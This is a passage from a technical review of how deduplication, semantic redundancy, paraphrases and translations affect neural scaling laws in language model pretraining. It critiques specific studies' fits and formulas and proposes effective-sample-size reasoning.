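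Most of the change came from larger models rather than longer training, which points to the model-size term A/N^a that the simplified law leaves out. Mohri and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks, some of them useless. If the model has too little capacity to learn every task, useless tasks can displace useful ones. Above a certain capacity, it learns them all and this displacement stops.

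Their own curves for raw and filtered web text also cross, but those runs repeat a small pool many times, so part of the effect comes from a shortage of data. With a 15-million-parameter model, the raw text seemed unlikely ever to overtake the text from the four looser filters. One of the filters targets redundancy directly by dropping documents with many repeated lines or phrases, and it kept 45 per cent of the text. At every compute level, at least two of the other versions of the text did better than this one.

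Selecting data for coverage may have a different effect from selecting it for quality. Tirumala and colleagues reported that D4's gains grew with model size, the opposite trend. This growth could come from a higher exponent or a lower floor, but they tested too few model sizes to tell which.

### Compressibility, density and the best split

Other research looks for a property of text that predicts its scaling exponent. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated artificial languages from grammars of increasing complexity and measured how far gzip, a common compression program, could shrink them. Pandey then trained models with 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens. The fitted data exponent b fell from 1.31 for the simplest language to 0.14 for the most complex. Under these fits, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the best model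 size by 13 for the simplest language but only by about 2.5 for the most complex.

The trend is large, but the individual fits are unreliable. Four of the five fitted laws have a negative loss floor E, in one case −1,693, although cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero. Each model also learned and predicted a different language, so the exponents describe different tasks, whereas a developer who prunes changes the training text and wants to do better on the same test.

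Pandey's measure is also a poor guide to duplication across documents. It compresses each document separately, so a corpus with 100 copies of every page gets the same score as one with a single copy of each. It does detect repetition within a page, but it may not distinguish repeated sales phrases from a clear explanation, since both can compress well.

The claim that better text favours larger models comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *ScalingFilter* (2024), DeepSeek compared datasets of known quality and found that the best model size grew faster with compute when the data was better. *ScalingFilter* bases a quality filter on this relationship and calls DeepSeek's experiments extensive, while Pandey calls them cursory. If the finding holds, better data changes the scaling law's exponents, since a lower B alone would make the best model larger by the same factor at every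 budget. DeepSeek attributes the effect to good text being clearer and becoming easier to predict after enough training. By that account, the effect depends on predictability, which deduplication does not necessarily increase.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, address redundancy more directly. They group documents by embedding and call a corpus dense if it has many closely similar documents. Across more than 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters, they found that improvement slowed more on dense corpora than the usual scaling law predicts. They therefore multiply the law's data term by a factor that grows with the number of training tokens, which flattens the curve.

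The observation is plausible, but the theory offered to explain it is faulty. Chen and colleagues write the information from n examples of dense text as a constant times n^(-α), with α positive, and insert this into a formula for performance, which would make performance fall to zero as data increased. They seem to have confused the total information with the information added by the next example, which does shrink. Adding a factor to the law will also improve almost any fit.

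Ordinary duplicates could produce the same slowdown without any change in how models learn from new text. For example, a corpus might contain 10 copies of each of 1 trillion unique tokens, and a model might learn nothing from repeated copies. A random sample of 100 billion tokens would be 96 per cent distinct, but a sample of 1 trillion would be only 65 per cent distinct, so ten times as many training tokens would include only 6.8 times as many distinct tokens. If the loss fell with an exponent of 0.30 in distinct tokens, it would appear to fall with an exponent of 0.25 in total training tokens over this range.

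Deduplication would restore the steeper curve, and someone who compared the two might report a change of exponent. In a sense that would be right, because the saving does grow with scale. But it stops growing when the trillion unique tokens run out. (Redundancy may also increase with the size of the model, which would bend the curve further.)

### Telling an exponent from a constant

A changed exponent is hard to distinguish from a constant saving when experiments cover a narrow range of dataset sizes. Over a tenfold range of data, raising the exponent b from 0.30 to 0.35 changes the ratio between the data term's values at the two ends by 12 per cent. A line that assumes a constant saving and is fitted through the middle would be wrong by only about 6 per cent at each end. If the data term falls from 0.2 to 0.1 over that range, the errors are about 0.012 and 0.006 in loss, close to the smallest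 differences that researchers can measure reliably.

The fitted exponent also depends on the estimate of the loss floor, E. Suppose the same data term falls from 0.2 to 0.1 with a true exponent of 0.30. Setting E too high by 0.02 gives an exponent of 0.35, and setting it too low by 0.02 gives 0.26. An error of less than 1 per cent of a total loss of 2.5 is enough to create or hide the whole difference in exponent.

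Changing the validation text also changes E. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested their models on text from outside the training distribution, the fitted E rose from 3.44 to 4.55, while the exponent stayed near 0.40. (Their E includes the penalty for model size, since they trained only one size.) Bansal and colleagues also found similar exponents on web, news, patent and Wikipedia text. The exponent therefore seems steadier than E, but only if each validation text has its own E in the fit. Comparing two corpora, each on its own held-out pages, would be misleading, because removing easily predicted adverts from a corpus raises the average loss on the pages that remain.

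Mohri and colleagues made two projections of the amount of compute at which raw web text becomes best, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Both fits were almost perfectly straight, and both gave about 10^30 operations. But the target pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiments, and both fits use the same runs, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bend in the trend beyond the tested range.

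A reliable comparison needs many model sizes and token budgets for each version of a corpus. The largest study designed this way is *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), for which Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. Their 23 datasets differ in deduplication, rule-based filtering and rewriting by a language model. They recommend evaluating and ranking methods of preparing text by fitting scaling laws, instead of comparing scores at a single size.

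Even a small difference in exponent can change the ranking of two corpora as scale increases. If one corpus has a data term 10 per cent lower in a small trial and the other has an exponent 0.02 higher, the second overtakes the first only with about 194 times as much data as the trial used. In DataComp-LM, rankings at 1.4 billion parameters predicted those at 6.9 billion well, so large differences in exponent are unlikely among the ten corpora compared. But a fivefold increase in model size and data would not have revealed a difference of 0.02.

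## Why the same corpus may be more redundant for a larger model

Kazdan and colleagues argue that the redundancy of a corpus depends partly on the model being trained, whereas deduplication programs only compare the pages with each other. Training a weak model on an English page changes it quite differently from training it on the French translation, because the model responds mainly to the words on the page. A stronger model represents the content behind the words, so both pages change it in similar ways. If this is right, a corpus that is varied enough for a small trial run could be repetitive for the full-sized model.

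Kazdan and colleagues did not have the compute to train a large model on semantic duplicates, so they combine measurements on existing models, a survey of one corpus and training runs with small models. Their argument depends on how well these three kinds of evidence fit together.

### Gradients of a text and its translation

Training a model on a document involves computing a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. Documents whose gradients point in similar directions change the model in similar ways. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 texts from the deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens. They made six altered versions of each text by translating it into Chinese, French or German, dropping 5 per cent of the words, replacing 5 per cent of the characters, or capitalising every other letter. For each of a range of models,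 they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and altered texts, and compared it with the similarity between the gradients of unrelated English texts.

In the weaker models, several kinds of altered text were no closer to their originals than an unrelated English page was, while in stronger models the altered versions were consistently closer. This gap also grew during training, and larger models reached a given gap in fewer steps.

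*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports a similar trend. Influence functions estimate how much a training text affects a model's response to a given prompt. In an 810-million-parameter model, the English texts that most affected two English prompts had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those prompts. This influence across languages grew gradually with model size, up to 52 billion parameters.

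Neither result shows that a translation becomes equivalent to a copy. Kazdan and colleagues measure the separation as the probability that a text and its altered version have more similar gradients than an unrelated pair. If the gradient similarity is between 0.04 and 0.06 for unrelated pairs and between 0.10 and 0.12 for translations, this probability is 100 per cent, but the translations are still far below the 1 that an exact copy would score.

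The influence-function paper also treats the trend as good news, since it means that models generalise better between languages. Both interpretations follow from the same arithmetic. A small training step on text x lowers the loss on text y by roughly

step size × (gradient of x · gradient of y)

When the two gradients align, training on the English page also improves the model's predictions on the French one. The model then has less to learn from the French page, but only because it learned more from the English page.

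### Effective sample size

Kazdan and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for how many independent documents a corpus is worth. Suppose each of n documents expresses one of K equally common meanings, chosen at random. Subtract the average gradient from each document's gradient, and call the average squared length of the remainder σ². A share p of σ² comes from the document's meaning, and the rest comes from its wording. The derivation then takes three steps:

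- For two documents with the same meaning, the product of the remainders averages pσ², because the wording parts are unrelated. For documents with different meanings it averages zero.
- The squared length of the mean of all n remainders is the sum of all n² products divided by n². The n products of a document with itself contribute nσ². The other n(n − 1) products each involve a shared meaning with probability 1/K, so they contribute n(n − 1)pσ²/K. The result is (σ²/n) × (1 + p(n − 1)/K).
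- For independent documents, it would be σ² divided by their number. The corpus is therefore worth

n_eff = n / (1 + p(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of K/p. The table applies the formula to 100 million meanings, for a weak model with p = 0.1 and a strong one with p = 0.8. These values of p are illustrations, not measurements.

| Documents | Worth at p = 0.1 | Worth at p = 0.8 |
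|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 286 million | 95 million |
| 800 million | 444 million | 108 million |
| No limit | 1 billion | 125 million |

Doubling the corpus from 400 million documents increases its value by 56 per cent for the weak model but only 14 per cent for the strong one.

If some meanings are more common than others, K becomes one divided by the chance that two random documents share a meaning, which can be much smaller than the number of meanings. If 1 million of the 100 million meanings account for half of the documents, as heavily used templates might, K drops to about 4 million.

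The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it describes the average gradient of a model whose weights are fixed. In the runs of Chai and Xiong, a second epoch was almost as good as fresh text. The formula implies that it would add nothing, because exact copies have p = 1 for every model, and processing each of K documents twice leaves the average gradient unchanged and n_eff at K. But training proceeds in small steps, and a model rarely learns everything it can from a document in one step. Even perfectly aligned gradients can therefore be useful, at least for the first few repeats, and a translation should keep at least as much of its value as an exact copy.

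### Nearest neighbours in a growing sample

Larger models usually train on more text, so each document is more likely to have a close match. To see how quickly matches accumulate, Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from the same version of FineWeb-Edu. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between each document and its nearest neighbour in the sample.

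If embeddings were spread evenly in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour would shrink as N^(-1/d), where N is now the number of documents in the sample. For small distances, the cosine gap is proportional to the distance squared, so it would shrink as N^(-2/d). With d = 20, ten times as many documents would reduce the gap by about a fifth. The measured gaps followed a power law for small samples, but shrank much faster beyond about 10 million documents. In Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million documents written by a language model, the faster shrinking began at a sample size about ten times smaller.

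Ordinary near-copies could produce the same bend. Suppose that a fifth of the 190 million documents each have one near-copy somewhere in the corpus. A small random sample will rarely include both members of a pair:

| Documents in the sample | Chance that a document's near-copy is also in it | Share of the sample with a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 5% | 1% |
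| 100 million | 53% | 11% |

Near-copies would barely affect the average gap at 1 million documents but would lower it noticeably at 100 million. Penedo and colleagues' simulation of identical snapshots showed the same effect of sample size. The redundancy is still real, because a model trained on the full corpus processes both copies. But the position of the bend then depends on how much of the corpus was sampled, and does not mark a point at which the web has no new content left.

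The difference in corpus size also weakens the comparison with synthetic text. The FineWeb-Edu collection is about 4.3 times as large as Recycling-the-Web, so with an equal share of near-copies, the Recycling-the-Web curve would bend 4.3 times sooner. Greater repetition in synthetic text could then explain only the remaining factor of about 2.3. A fairer test would draw samples from two corpora of equal size.

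The embeddings may add to the crowding. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their embeddings are imperfect, and they used EmbeddingGemma, the same model that produced many false matches for CuraWeb's developers. Web text also covers some subjects far more densely than others, so an even spread is an unrealistic baseline. In one caption, Kazdan and colleagues describe the rise in matches above fixed similarity thresholds as what an even spread would predict, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of unexpected crowding.

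### Why small trial runs mislead

Kazdan and colleagues then trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text sampled at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter and compared it with one trained on text with almost no repeats. When the pool was small, the smallest models did about as well as their counterparts, but the gap grew quickly with model size. A developer who extrapolated from the small models would therefore have expected a lower loss than the large ones achieved.

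These runs repeated exact copies, which Kazdan and colleagues describe as a pessimistic stand-in for semantic duplicates. But a document and its exact copy have identical gradients in any model, small or large. The runs therefore leave out the effect the researchers set out to study, and larger models' greater sensitivity to meaning cannot explain why the penalty grew.

The amount of repetition can differ between models trained on the same pool. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model made about 7 passes over the smallest pool, and the largest made about 69. Chai and Xiong's cost variable z, which rises with model size when the pool is fixed, increases more than a hundredfold between these two models.

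The practical warning still applies, because developers also have a limited supply of text. Wang and Kanamori (2026) provide independent evidence in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They repeated 100 million tokens of specialised text, which always made up 80 per cent of the training mix. On mathematical text, 16 passes were better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 and used half as many training tokens. On court opinions, using the number of passes that was best for an 80-million-parameter model raised the 520-million-parameter model's loss by 2.5.

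Wang and Kanamori address this by studying how the loss curves change across several small models, then testing a shortlist of three repeat counts at the larger size. On medical text and court opinions, the shortlist included the best of the seven original counts at both 200 million and 520 million parameters.

Kazdan and colleagues propose a correction instead. They model the fractional increase in loss as

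increase = a × C^β × K^(−γ)

where C is the training compute and a, β and γ are fitted constants. K is unknown for a real corpus, so they estimate it from how close documents are to their nearest neighbours in a sample of N. Let m be the average similarity, m₀ the average without any shared meanings, and m₁ the typical similarity of two documents that share one. The fraction of documents with a match is then

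q = (m − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀)

and K is about (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q)).

Suppose a sample of 1 million documents has m = 0.84 and m₀ = 0.80. If matches are exact copies, m₁ is 1, q is 0.20 and K is about 4.5 million. If matches typically score 0.95, q is 0.27 and K is about 3.2 million. In Kazdan and colleagues' runs, the corrected law predicted the loss with an average error of 0.8 per cent using the true K and 0.9 per cent using the estimate. But the copies in those runs were exact, so m₁ was known, and a nearly copy-free sample was available for measuring m₀. For semantic duplicates, a developer would have to calibrate m₁ on known examples, such as translations, and would struggle to find web text without shared meanings to measure m₀.

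### Tests with real paraphrases

Qin and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they trained their models on paraphrases as well as on repeats. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, for instance as a list of questions and answers or as a table. The researchers then fitted the most that such text could ever add, as a multiple r of the original corpus:

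r = e^30.50 × (U/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30)

N is again the number of parameters, and U is the number of original tokens. The table compares this limit with their limit for plain repetition, at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Most that repeats can add | Most that paraphrases can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

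As models grow, paraphrases lose value much faster than repeats do, as one would expect if larger models treated paraphrases more like copies. Something else must also be reducing their value, because a paraphrase equivalent to a copy should be worth as much as a copy, and by 600 million parameters the paraphrases are worth far less. The cause may be the quality and style of the rewriting, since a small model wrote the paraphrases in a few set formats, while Qin and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary documents. The limits also come from a fitted law, which has the weaknesses that Chai and Xiong identified.

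Evidence from larger models suggests the opposite. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued training OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 36 recent documents (computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports). They compared three versions of the data: the originals repeated, the originals plus nine paraphrases of each, and the originals plus a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers on the same material. Each version had the same number of tokens about the 36 documents. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when training resumed under its original pretraining conditions.

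| Added text | Facts stated in the documents | Inferences from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Explanations in new formats helped, even with questions about facts that the originals state directly. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from them, and the benefit grew with model size from 7 billion parameters up. Plain paraphrases made no consistent difference here, and helped models of at least 7 billion parameters only when training batches were small, where repeating the originals alone soon led to overfitting.

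The two findings are compatible if the texts in each overlap in different ways. Kazdan and colleagues define semantic duplicates as documents with the same meaning that differ only on the surface. A good textbook chapter states the same facts as a paper but also explains how they connect, though an embedding model may still place the two close together. The experiment measured knowledge of 36 documents, not the loss on general text, so it does not show that a corpus full of such explanations would be best overall.

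### Translations as training text

Translations also help models in ways that a loss measured on English text doesn't capture. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) compares models trained on mainly English text, on separate texts in other languages, and on parallel text, which pairs passages with their translations. In experiments with English, Chinese and Indonesian, parallel text significantly improved translation and common-sense reasoning in the non-English languages. It helped more when used in a second stage of training than when mixed in at random.

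Some developers now create semantic duplicates of this kind on purpose. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a parallel corpus in ten languages, built by machine-translating 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and a model trained on it from scratch. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compares treating a document and its translation as separate examples with joining them in one training sequence. Judged by meaning alone, these corpora are extremely redundant, but for a language with little good text of its own, a translated page may be the best available. Whether a translation is a duplicate therefore depends on the model's size and on which languages the developer wants it to learn.

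### Similarity thresholds and synthetic text

If redundancy grows with the model, developers should not choose a threshold for semantic deduplication, such as SemDeDup's ε, on a small trial model and then apply it unchanged to a large one. In the earlier example, keeping one document per meaning would leave 100 million documents, all independent. For the weak model that would be a heavy loss, from 286 million to 100 million. For the strong one it would be a slight gain, from 95 million to 100 million, with a quarter of the text to process. (The gain arises because random draws represent some meanings much more often than others.)

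These numbers overstate the case for a looser definition of a duplicate. The formula undervalues the first few repeats, and no embedding model sorts documents cleanly by meaning. False matches became much more common at lower similarities in CuraWeb's tests, so a developer who lowers the threshold for a larger model would also delete more pages that only share a subject. Running trials at several model sizes is safer than adjusting the threshold by formula.

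Kazdan and colleagues warn that extra synthetic tokens may add little if they repeat the same meanings. The evidence for this is clearest for plain paraphrases, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest asking the generator for different kinds of explanation instead. The generator need not be especially strong, because accuracy after training did not depend on its size or its own knowledge of the material across eleven generator configurations. Counting source documents as well as generated tokens would help show how much of a synthetic corpus is new.

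Later work on repetition has not settled the main claim of Kazdan and colleagues. Two later studies, one by Chudnovsky and colleagues (including Kazdan) and one by Chai and Xiong, cite their paper but tested exact repeats. Kazdan and colleagues themselves call for training large models on semantically deduplicated text. To isolate the effect, such a test would need several model sizes, each trained with and without semantic duplicates on equal numbers of tokens, and enough unique text that exact repetition did not increase with model size. D4's gains did grow with model size, as the theory predicts, but D4 also removes typical documents that are not duplicates.
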